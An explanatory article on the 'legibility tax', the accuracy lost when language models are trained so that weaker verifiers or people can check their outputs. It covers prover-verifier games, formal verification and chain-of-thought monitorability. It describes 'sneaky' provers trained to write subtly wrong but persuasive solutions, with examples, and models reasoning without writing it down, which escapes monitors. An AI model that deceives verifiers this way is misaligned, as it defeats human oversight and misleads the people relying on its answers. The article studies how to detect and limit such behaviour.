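# The legibility tax: how much capability is lost when outputs are optimized for checkability

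## What is a legibility tax, and how is it measured?

A legibility tax is the capability an AI system loses when it is trained to give answers that others can check, compared with being trained only to give right answers. The term comes from work on large language models. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one version of a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model could check, and another version only to get the answers right. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the checkable version was about 60% accurate, compared with 80% for the other version.

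Developers want checkable answers because people now rely on AI systems for work they cannot easily redo themselves. There is no strong reason to accept uncheckable answers if making them checkable reduces accuracy only slightly. But if the loss is large, a company that insists on checkable answers will sell a worse product than a competitor that does not.

### One problem, several solutions

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the experiment for general readers, prints several of the model's attempts at a word problem. Aliya is 3 years old, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The model has to find the father's age. Before it was trained for checkability, it wrote two short lines that never mention Aliya and reached 45. After five rounds of that training, it reached the same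 answer with a sentence for each step, stating Aliya's age, multiplying it by 3 to get 9 for Shawna, and multiplying that by 5 to get 45 for her father.

When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for its final answer, its solutions grew longer and it worked each question in several different ways. Late in training, the text became largely unintelligible, even where the answer was still correct. People with little time to judge these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did on less heavily optimized ones.

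OpenAI also prints solutions that the model wrote to be wrong but persuasive. One follows the right steps but gives 5 × 9 as 36. Another multiplies Aliya's age by 5 where the problem calls for 3, which makes Shawna 15 and her father 75. Every multiplication in the second solution is correct, so a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

### Provers, verifiers and checkability

Researchers call the stronger system, which gives an answer and its justification, the prover. The verifier is the weaker or simpler system that judges the answer, and it can be a small model, a person, or a program that checks proofs. In OpenAI's main experiment, the verifier was a language model trained with about a thousandth of the computation used for the prover.

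Write x for a problem and z for a proposed solution, including its final answer. The verifier returns a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the answer is right. Checkability then has two parts:

- **Completeness:** if an honest prover's solution z is correct, then v(x, z) = 1.
- **Soundness:** if a solution z is incorrect, then v(x, z) = 0, even if a prover produced it in order to get a wrong answer accepted.

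Either condition is easy to meet alone. A verifier that accepts everything is complete, and one that rejects everything is sound.

This definition of completeness comes from Kim and Lee. Kirchner and colleagues also required the prover to get every problem right, which makes accuracy part of checkability and so makes it hard to describe a trade-off between the two. Under Kim and Lee's narrower definition, a model can get a fifth of its problems wrong and still be perfectly checkable, provided the verifier rejects the wrong answers. The legibility tax is the accuracy of a model trained only for correctness minus the accuracy of a comparable model trained for both correctness and checkability.

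No neural network meets either condition exactly. Kirchner and colleagues settled for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions. The verifier also has to reject most of the wrong solutions that a limited amount of adversarial training can find. Any measured tax therefore applies to one verifier and one strength of attack, and would probably change if either did.

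Legibility, in the looser, everyday sense, is how readily a person or a weaker model can tell whether an output is correct. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) notes that usage varies, and tests whether a weak model can finish a problem when given only the first part of a strong model's reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) scores reasoning from 0 to 4 on whether a human can follow it, and confused or mistaken reasoning can still earn full marks. The solution that ends in 75 is easy to follow in this sense, but it is still a problem for a verifier, and the legibility tax is about what a verifier can catch.

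Explainability, by contrast, concerns how the system reached its answer. An explanation describes the model's own reasoning, whether right or wrong, and Kirchner and colleagues note that it can be arbitrarily complex. Someone checking that Shawna's father is 45 doesn't need this explanation. The steps the model wrote down would establish the answer even if it had reached 45 by an unrelated route.

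### The alignment tax and its three kinds

The legibility tax is one case of an alignment tax, the extra resources or performance given up to make sure that an AI system does what people intend, compared with building one without that assurance. The online forum LessWrong describes two extremes. Alignment might require no sacrifice, so there would be no reason to skip it, or it might eliminate all of the system's performance, so the aligned system would be useless.

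Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers on the experiment above, had earlier described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax means the finished system gives worse results, or needs more computation per answer to give the same results. A development tax is the extra labour, money or training computation needed to build the system. A time-to-deployment tax is the extra calendar time before anyone can use it.

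Developers have usually measured performance taxes by the drop in a model's benchmark scores. Leike proposes measuring the extra computation the model needs at inference, when it answers questions, to recover its original score. This measure converts more directly into money. If the model needs T% more computation, the tax is T%. One simple way to use extra computation is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and a scoring method picks the best. A model that always needs best-of-2 to recover its original score does twice the work on each question, so its tax is 100%.

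Converting a drop in accuracy into extra computation requires knowing something about why the model fails. Suppose a model trained only for correctness solves 75% of a set of problems and a legible version solves 50%. If the legible version's failures are random from one try to the next, and the scoring method always finds a right answer when there is one, two tries succeed with probability 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. The legible version then needs twice the computation to match the other model, so a gap of 25 percentage points amounts to a tax of 100%. But if the legible version fails on the same half of the problems every time, no number of tries closes the gap, and the tax has no finite value.

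Leike also considers a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of its tasks, and calculates the tax as 4 × 10% = 40%. By his definition, it should be 30%. Over 100 tasks of equal size, the model writes one answer for each of 90 tasks and four for each of the other 10, for a total of 130 answers, compared with 100 for the unaligned model. The 40% figure includes the first answer to each of those 10 tasks, which the unaligned model would also write. In general, using best-of-n on a fraction f of tasks adds a tax of f × (n − 1). Multiplying by n would make the tax in the best-of-2 case 200% instead of 100%.

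Leike offers rough figures from OpenAI for the other taxes. He guessed that InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months. By 2022 the process took about three, because the team could reuse data and code.

The legibility tax is strictly a performance tax, but producing a legible model can also increase the other taxes. Prover-verifier training takes several alternating rounds, in which a prover learns to convince a verifier and the verifier learns not to be fooled, while training for correctness alone needs only one model and one run.

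### Proving a sorting function correct

Few studies have measured the legibility tax in language models so far. The record is longer in software, where some programmers use formal verification, a very high standard of checkability. They prove mathematically that a program meets a written specification, and a computer checks each step of the proof.

Take a function that sorts a list of whole numbers. The specification is a precise statement of what the function must return, and writing one is harder than it sounds. The operating-systems blog microkerneldude, in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), works through the conditions it would need:

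1. The output is a list of whole numbers.
2. It is as long as the input.
3. No number in it is smaller than the one before.
4. Every number in it occurs in the input.
5. Every number occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

If the function's input is [7, 3, 7], a useless program that returned [0, 1, 2] would satisfy conditions 1 to 3. Condition 4 rules out that output but still allows [3, 3, 7]. Adding condition 5 leaves [3, 7, 7] as the only acceptable output. Each added condition makes the proof more work, even though the code stays the same.

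The code can be any program that sorts correctly. Suppose it takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in a new list. The proof follows the same steps. The new list starts empty, so it is trivially in order. If it is in order and holds exactly the numbers taken so far, then inserting one more keeps it in order and adds exactly that number. After the last step, the new list is in order and holds exactly the original numbers, as the five conditions require. This proof covers every list, while testing would only show that the function works on the lists somebody tried.

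Proof assistants such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are programs in which people write these arguments in full detail and have them checked. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that they check each argument down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, which takes so many steps that a computer is generally needed. In Lean, every proof has to pass through a small component called the kernel, which Breitner (2026) describes in *Riemann con leche* as the trusted part around which the rest is built. The kernel is the verifier here, and whoever writes the program and its proof is the prover. This verifier is not trained, and its soundness depends on the rules of logic and on the programmers having implemented them correctly.

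A simple verifier of this sort can check work that people struggle to read. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). People have been slower to understand it. The November 22 version of a 265-page working guide, which Rubinstein (2026) makes available in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright. Lean's kernel can check the whole proof, but mathematicians find it very hard to read, so it makes little sense to speak of legibility without naming the verifier.

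### What a proof leaves to trust

The trusted base is everything that a proof does not cover but that must be right for its guarantee to hold. It includes the specification, since a flawless proof of the wrong statement is of little use. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Lean blog Xena, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, but is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that statement. A true statement that is weaker than intended is more troublesome, because its proof will pass. Of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

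The checker is also part of the trusted base. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) recounts how Ramana Kumar exploited a bug in Lean's kernel to make it accept a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A second, independent checker also accepted the refutation. Lean now ships with a checker that has its own proof of consistency. According to de Moura (2026) in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, this removes programming mistakes in the kernel as a source of error. Bugs in the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, remain possible.

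For ordinary software, the list of things users must trust is longer. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues verified in *seL4* (2009). This kind of kernel is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and is unrelated to a proof assistant's kernel. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, users must still trust some handwritten assembly code, the startup code, and the handling of memory caches. They no longer have to trust the compiler on hardware for which an automatic tool can verify the compiler's output.

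### Interactive and automated proving

The effort required depends largely on who finds the proof. In interactive proving, a person works out the argument and enters it into a proof assistant piece by piece. In automated proving, the programmer states the conditions and a program called a solver searches for the proof, though the programmer often still has to supply a key fact, such as that the new list stays in order after each step.

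Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, describes spending entire days on interactive proofs of quite simple things. Solvers handle easy cases well, but they can easily run for hours with no sign of whether they will finish, and experienced users learn to structure their code around what the solver can handle. Microkerneldude, writing in April 2025, likewise finds that automated proving takes relatively little effort where it works but is very limited in the specifications it can handle. Language models that write proofs have since become another form of automation and may well change the comparison.

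All three of Leike's taxes have counterparts in verified software, where labour is usually measured in person-years. Many of the figures come from seL4. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has estimated the labour for the whole project, and the group's page *The seL4 verification project* lists unfinished work.

| Tax | Form in verified software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Slower code | Klein and colleagues report that seL4 performs comparably to other fast kernels of its family. De Moura reports that Lean's verified checker executes 0.69 times as many instructions as the official one. |
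| Development | Person-years of proof work | Microkerneldude puts seL4's verification at 20 person-years, of which 11 went on the kernel's own proof and the rest largely on reusable libraries. Trustworthy Systems put design, documentation, implementation and verification together at about 25, and expect that a repeat would take under 10. |
| Time-to-deployment | Delay before new features have proofs | Trustworthy Systems list proofs for a new scheduler and a multi-core version of seL4 as work in progress, without a figure for the delay. |

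## How much accuracy did prover-verifier training cost?

Kirchner and colleagues first measured the legibility tax in language models, and theirs is still the main measurement. They plot accuracy but don't give the numbers in the text, so the usual figures of 60% and 80% are Kim and Lee's reading of the plot. On that reading, training for checkability lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. Several features of the experiment probably made the gap wider than checkability requires. The only direct replication so far used small open models and found an even larger gap.

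### The original game

Prover-verifier training comes from the game introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The game is adapted from complexity theory, which studies how a limited but trusted verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrusted prover. Here, both players are neural networks and every question has a yes-or-no answer. Training rewards the verifier for answering correctly, and it rewards the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. The prover therefore does best by sending good evidence when the correct answer is yes and by misleading the verifier when it is no.

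Whether the verifier learns to check anything depends on the order in which the players choose their strategies. Anil and colleagues compared eight orderings by their equilibria, where neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier could use any information against it. If both commit at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, since neither gains by changing alone. If the verifier chooses its strategy after seeing the problem, it can in theory choose "output the right answer" without checking anything.

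The game works as intended when the verifier commits to a strategy before the problem appears and the prover then makes its best reply. The prover will exploit any weakness in the verifier's checks, so the verifier's best strategy is one without weaknesses. Game theorists call the result a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. Anil and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, reaching this equilibrium is equivalent to having a complete and sound checking method.

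The researchers tried the game on two toy tasks. In one, the verifier had to decide whether a 10-by-10 image contained a blue plus sign, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus sign or, if there wasn't one, of the most convincing patch, which the verifier rejected. The researchers then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimizing the messages directly. The verifier was almost never fooled. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false claim under the same attacks.

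### Helpful and sneaky provers

A word problem can have any number as its answer, so there is no fixed answer, such as "yes", for a prover to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues therefore had the verifier judge whole solutions, and had a single language model play two prover roles, assigned at random. The helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly. In the sneaky role, the model is also prompted to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and not to point it out.

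Let h(x) and s(x) be the helpful and sneaky solutions to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise. The verifier's objective is to minimize

½ E[ℓ(v(x, h(x)), c(x, h(x)))] + ½ E[ℓ(v(x, s(x)), c(x, s(x)))]

where E is the average over problems and ℓ is a penalty that is zero only when the verifier's score v equals c. Half of the solutions come from a prover that earns reward by fooling the verifier.

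The prover's reward depends on the verifier's score and on whether the solution fits the prover's role. The theory requires two things of this reward:

- Any solution that fits the role earns more than any solution that does not, whatever their scores.
- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

The paper's Theorem 1 states that, with these objectives, the players are at a verifier-leading equilibrium if and only if completeness and soundness both hold. Completeness here has the stronger meaning, in which the helpful prover also gets every problem right. If both properties hold, the verifier makes no errors, and neither prover can improve, because the helpful prover already has the top score for a right answer and the sneaky prover scores zero with any wrong answer. If the verifier would instead give some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover could earn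 more by switching to that solution, so the players are not at an equilibrium.

The theorem's assumptions are unrealistic. It allows the prover to be any fixed function from problems to solutions, whereas a language model can represent only some of these functions and its output varies randomly. The proof also assumes that an error-free verifier is available, but a small model may not be able to verify solutions without error. Even if an equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to find it.

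The 2021 result from Anil and colleagues also depends on the restrictions they placed on each player's strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that without these restrictions, an equilibrium need not be a valid proof system, or vice versa.

### One round of training

Kirchner and colleagues used GSM, a collection of grade-school word problems, and added 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT. They split the training problems into two halves, so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same one. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had been lightly trained on mathematical text. Each round went as follows:

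1. The researchers collect solutions to the verifier's half of the problems, with equal numbers right and wrong. In round 0, these come from the starting model. In later rounds, some come from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The verifier trains on comparisons between solutions to the same problem, learning to score right ones above wrong ones.
3. The prover receives a problem from its own half and a role, and writes a batch of solutions.
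4. The verifier scores the batch. The training program subtracts the batch's average from each score and turns the result into a reward.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the prover towards solutions that earn more.
6. In the main run, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The new solutions then join the verifier's training data.

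Both models go back to their starting weights at the beginning of each round, so only the data carries over. The verifier in the theorem is optimized against the best possible attack, but in practice it learns only from attacks that earlier provers have found.

The reward in step 4 puts convincingness before role. Any solution that scores at or below the batch average gets −1. A solution that scores above average gets its margin over the average if it fits the role, and minus that margin if it does not. The following invented batch, for a helpful prover, has an average score of 1:

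| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, very convincing | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Wrong, fairly convincing | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Right, unconvincing | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1 |

The second solution is wrong but gets a higher reward than the third, which is correct. This violates the theorem's first condition. It may also have lowered the helpful prover's accuracy, since training discourages correct answers that the verifier scores low.

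The researchers kept this reward because it worked better than one closer to the theory. The alternative gave −2 to every solution that did not fit its role and gave the rest the verifier's score. With that reward, the sneaky prover did not consistently need longer to fool the verifier in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles had drifted into different styles, so the verifier could have separated right from wrong by style without learning to check the mathematics. A very small classifier could indeed tell the two roles apart throughout training with the alternative reward. With the reward they kept, it could do so in early rounds but did little better than chance by the last one.

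### What people and verifiers could catch

The prover trained only for correctness was the most accurate and the hardest for people to judge. People's accuracy fell most on problems the prover could not reliably solve, where a check would be most useful.

In the main human study, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements of whether a solution was valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The researchers balanced right and wrong solutions, and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance. As checkability training went on, the contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they judged the starting model's, although the helpful prover solved substantially more problems.

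OpenAI reports that prover-verifier training raised accuracy half as much as training only for correctness. If the prover-verifier model solved 60% of the problems and the correctness-only model solved 80%, the starting model must have solved about 40%.

The verifiers also became harder to fool. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards and counted the training steps each needed to find a weakness. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computation resisted all three attacks from round 1 onwards, for the full 8,000 steps of each test. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until round 4.

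There is much less evidence on whether people can catch deliberate deception. The main human study used no sneaky solutions, so the errors were the model's ordinary mistakes. In a pilot, people caught fewer sneaky solutions from later rounds, but the pilot had only 10 contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

### Why very small and equal-sized verifiers failed

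Training went much the same way when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computation. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced provers that were neither accurate nor legible. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father contains repeated promises to introduce useful notations, starts counting in dollars and gives 385 as its answer. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate, but its solutions were hard to judge and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

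Kirchner and colleagues suggest a reason for each failure. A very small verifier may be unable to check the solutions, however clearly the prover writes them. If the verifier closely resembles the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes.

Later work gives some support to the first explanation. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier questions a prover over several turns before accepting or rejecting its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, the verifier's decisions were close to chance because it lacked enough knowledge of the subjects. Hammond and Adam-Day varied the verifier's size on a task of comparing networks of points. The prover helped most when the verifier could not do the task alone but could learn to do it with help.

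Poor settings are another possible explanation. Kirchner and colleagues tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, then used the same mixture for verifiers of every other size.

### The gap in computation

Leike measures the gap as extra computation. If each attempt by the checkable model has a 60% chance of being right, attempts are independent and the selector is perfect, two attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. That exceeds 80% but doubles the computation, a tax of about 100%. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike suggests that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market.

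A selector that good would not need two attempts at every problem. It could keep the first attempt when it is right and trigger a second only on the other 40% of problems. That would give the same 84% accuracy with a tax of 40%.

Real selectors make mistakes. Two independent attempts are both right 36% of the time, and exactly one is right 48% of the time. If the selector picks the right attempt with probability p when only one is right, overall accuracy is 0.36 + 0.48p. Reaching 80% accuracy requires p to be about 0.92. A selector that guesses at random has a p of 0.5, which leaves accuracy at 60%.

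The attempts are not independent either. Kirchner and colleagues report that for about a third of the problems in each round, all 128 sampled solutions were right or all 128 were wrong. This would practically never happen if every attempt at every problem had a 60% chance of success. Some problems are much easier for the model than others, and a second attempt adds little on the easy or impossible ones.

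This alone is enough to make the 100% figure too low. Suppose the model always solves 27% of the problems, never solves 6%, and solves each of the remaining 67% half the time. It would get about 60% right with one attempt but only 77% with two, even with a perfect selector. Dividing the 33% differently between always solved and never solved would not raise the two-attempt score if single-attempt accuracy stayed at 60%. The model would need a third attempt on each problem to pass 80%, which is a tax of 200%.

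However, the prover trained only for correctness came to write such long solutions that some hit the maximum length. Each of its attempts therefore probably used more computation than one from the checkable prover, so counting attempts overstates the legibility tax.

### Does the gap measure legibility?

Some of the 20-point loss may be unrelated to checkability. The helpful and sneaky provers share one set of weights, which Kirchner and colleagues think may be why the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round. The sneaky role also took up half of the prover's training, whereas the comparison model was trained only to get answers right. A helpful prover with its own weights and as much training as the comparison model might well have come closer to 80%.

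The prover also had to work out the answer and justify it in the same text. People solving a hard problem often try several approaches on scratch paper, then write up the one that worked. The checkable prover had no separate place to explore, so any exploration that confused the verifier lowered its reward. The researchers acknowledge that this may make their measurement too pessimistic. Kim and Lee also suggest that the lack of separate reasoning before the proof may be a main cause of the tax, and have tried using different models to solve the problem and justify the answer.

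Kirchner and colleagues mainly tuned the mixture of solutions from earlier rounds and took most other settings from ChatGPT's training, so the settings were not the best available. Better tuning could have raised the checkable prover's accuracy, though it might have raised the other prover's as well.

Kirchner and colleagues also point out that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they knew of no principled way to decide when to stop. Stopping early would show whether prover-verifier training is a good way to make outputs legible. If an early-stopped model were just as legible and also solved 60% of the problems, prover-verifier training would have gained nothing over stopping early, at least for human readers. The tax as defined here would not shrink, because it compares the checkable model with the most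 accurate one.

The direction of the bias from the choice of problems is less clear. GSM problems are easy and their solutions follow standard patterns. On harder problems, a small verifier might reject many correct solutions because it cannot follow them, which would increase the tax. Making the verifier robust to more than the three kinds of sneaky prover tested might also have reduced accuracy further.

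On balance, this training method substantially reduced these models' accuracy in the experiment. Shared weights and the single text are both avoidable, so 20 points is more likely to overestimate than underestimate the loss in grade-school mathematics. The result is weak evidence about the loss on harder work.

### Replications and later experiments

Kim and Lee repeated the joint training as a baseline for their own method. The starting model solved 9.6% of the test problems, their jointly trained prover solved 22.3%, and a model trained only for correctness solved 57.0%. Their prover therefore improved about a quarter as much as the correctness-only model, while OpenAI's prover improved half as much. If attempts were independent and the selector perfect, Kim and Lee's prover would need four attempts per problem to match the correctness-only model (1 − 0.777⁴ ≈ 0.64), which is a tax of 300%.

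Kim and Lee's replication confirms the direction of the effect but not its size. As at OpenAI, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after a certain point in training, which makes it less likely that the decline was specific to OpenAI's models. However, Kim and Lee used a Llama 2 prover with 7 billion parameters and a Qwen2 verifier with 1.5 billion, a much narrower gap than the thousandfold difference in OpenAI's main experiment. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, changed the reinforcement-learning algorithm and rescaled the verifier's scores. They stopped in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores.

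Other researchers trained or tested provers and verifiers without measuring whether the prover became less accurate. Hammond and Adam-Day trained GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier for eight rounds. The task was to decide whether a Python program met its description or contained a subtle bug. The verifier did best when it could question one or two provers over several turns, which improved its accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The programs were supplied in advance, so the prover had no solutions of its own that could get worse.

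*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes mathematical proofs and is rewarded according to a second model's grades, with no sneaky role. When asked to write a proof and assess it in one go, the model tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier found faults, so the researchers also rewarded accurate self-assessment. A legibility tax is hard to define here because a proof is correct only if its steps are, so a model can't be trained for the right answer alone, as it can on word problems with a final number to check.

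There is also some evidence that a more robust verifier can improve performance. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) applies verifier hardening to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training, including on tasks with no answer key. The researchers trained one model to find bad responses that a reward model scores highly, then added those responses to the reward model's training data. The resulting reward models were harder to exploit, and language models trained with them performed better. Checkability did not have to reduce performance there, because the comparison was with training on a weaker verifier. The legibility tax is measured by comparing a verifier's judgement with a perfect answer key, which most tasks don't have.

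Recent models may need less adversarial training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to graduate-level science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them without any special training or warning. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%), and 18 of 198 (9.1%) when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that the defence should stay convincing. A prover trained to fool Haiku would probably succeed more often, since these tests covered only two fixed sets of instructions.

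Roytburg and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in models not trained to be checkable. Across about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, the more accurate models tended to write reasoning that was less useful to weak models finishing the same problem (correlation −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for usefulness. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked first for usefulness, and its 70% accuracy was among the four highest, so an accurate model can still write reasoning that a weaker one can use. The 12 models also differ in size, training data and much else, so the correlation can't show how much accuracy any one of them would lose by becoming more legible.

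## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

Current reasoning models work through a problem in a chain of thought before writing an answer. Prover-verifier training is meant to make the answer checkable. Developers also want the chain of thought to stay readable, so that a monitor (a person or a second model) can check it for mistakes or cheating. In experiments on readable reasoning, models mostly lose fewer than the 20 points lost in grade-school mathematics. But these experiments also use a lower standard, because they rarely train a prover to deceive the reader.

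### Why written reasoning drifts

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct answers and for marking where its reasoning began and ended. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company deliberately put no other constraint on the reasoning. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

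The training method makes this unsurprising. For each question, the model writes 16 attempts, and the training program compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so every right attempt gets an A of about 1.7, whether it is written in clear English or an unreadable mixture of languages. Any writing habit that tends to accompany right answers will therefore spread, even if it makes the reasoning harder to read.

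*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compares monitoring a model's chain of thought to reusing something built for another purpose. Training shapes the chain of thought to help the model reach a good answer, and a monitor later uses it to predict the model's behaviour. The chain of thought can therefore lose information that only the monitor needs.

Drift isn't always fast, though. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) followed two of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. The reasoning was more useful to monitors after the first steps of training, and its usefulness then changed little. There is also reason to expect useful text on hard problems, because a language model does a fixed number of steps of internal computation for each word or part of a word it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought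 Monitorability*, argue that a long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text.

### Rewarding a single language

For R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If the target is English and 150 of 200 words are English, the reward is 0.75. The training program adds this to the reward for the answer.

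DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model trained with the reward did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the overall effect as a slight loss of performance, which the company accepted because people prefer readable text.

The finished R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). That is slightly higher than R1-Zero's 77.9%, but it doesn't show that making the reasoning readable didn't reduce capability. R1 also learned from thousands of examples of readable reasoning and went through further rounds of training, which could have offset a loss.

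Some of the accuracy lost to a language-consistency reward may have little to do with legibility. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a small model that learned to reason in the language of the question. When the researchers removed its language-consistency reward, its accuracy rose, but it answered every question in English. The model was probably better at reasoning in English. If so, English-speaking readers could have had readable reasoning without the lower accuracy.

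The language reward is also easy to satisfy because it counts words, so a page of unrelated English words would earn the maximum score. DeepSeek's result is good evidence that keeping a model's reasoning in one language reduces its capability only slightly, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of requiring reasoning that a reader can follow.

### The monitorability tax

OpenAI measured something closer to what a reader needs. It defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. Its 13 evaluations are of three kinds:

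- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell why the behaviour changed.
- **Process:** the problem has only a few valid solution routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** the monitor has to predict a property of the output that the researchers can measure separately.

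The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% of positives and clears 80% of negatives scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation varied by a factor of about a hundred. It gave each the same reinforcement learning in mathematics, science and coding, then tested each at several levels of reasoning effort, meaning how much the model writes before answering. A small model that reasoned longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. One likely reason is that a larger model does more computation for each word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

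The small model needs more total computation to reach the same ability, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. In an invented example, a large model uses 10 units of computation per word and writes 1,000 words, for a total of 10,000 units. A small one uses 1 unit per word but needs 15,000 words, for a total of 15,000, so the tax is 50%. The user may also wait longer, and OpenAI left that delay out of its comparison.

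OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of ability at equal computation. A developer could spend the extra 5,000 units on more reasoning from the large model, which would then do somewhat better than the small one. OpenAI describes this loss as small but doesn't give a single figure for it. The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably out of line with the others. The tests of ability also closely resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could differ on other tasks.

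Developers can also ask for readable reasoning only when they need it. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had made real use of a hint. The reasoning the models wrote in response gave monitors more information, especially when the original reasoning was short. If a developer questioned 5% of answers and each follow-up took as much compute as the original answer, the legibility tax would be only 5% more compute. The developer would still have to know which answers to question.

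### Training for informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning directly. Their method rewards a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model writes several chains, each with its own output. The method then compares how likely each output is after its own chain with its average likelihood after all the chains in the group.

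Suppose there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the chain's basic reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the output had a probability of 0.9 after both chains, the reward would be log(1) = 0, because reading the chain would not help predict the output. The researchers concentrated training on the less informative chains. They also penalized the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. This discourages it from giving ordinary words private meanings.

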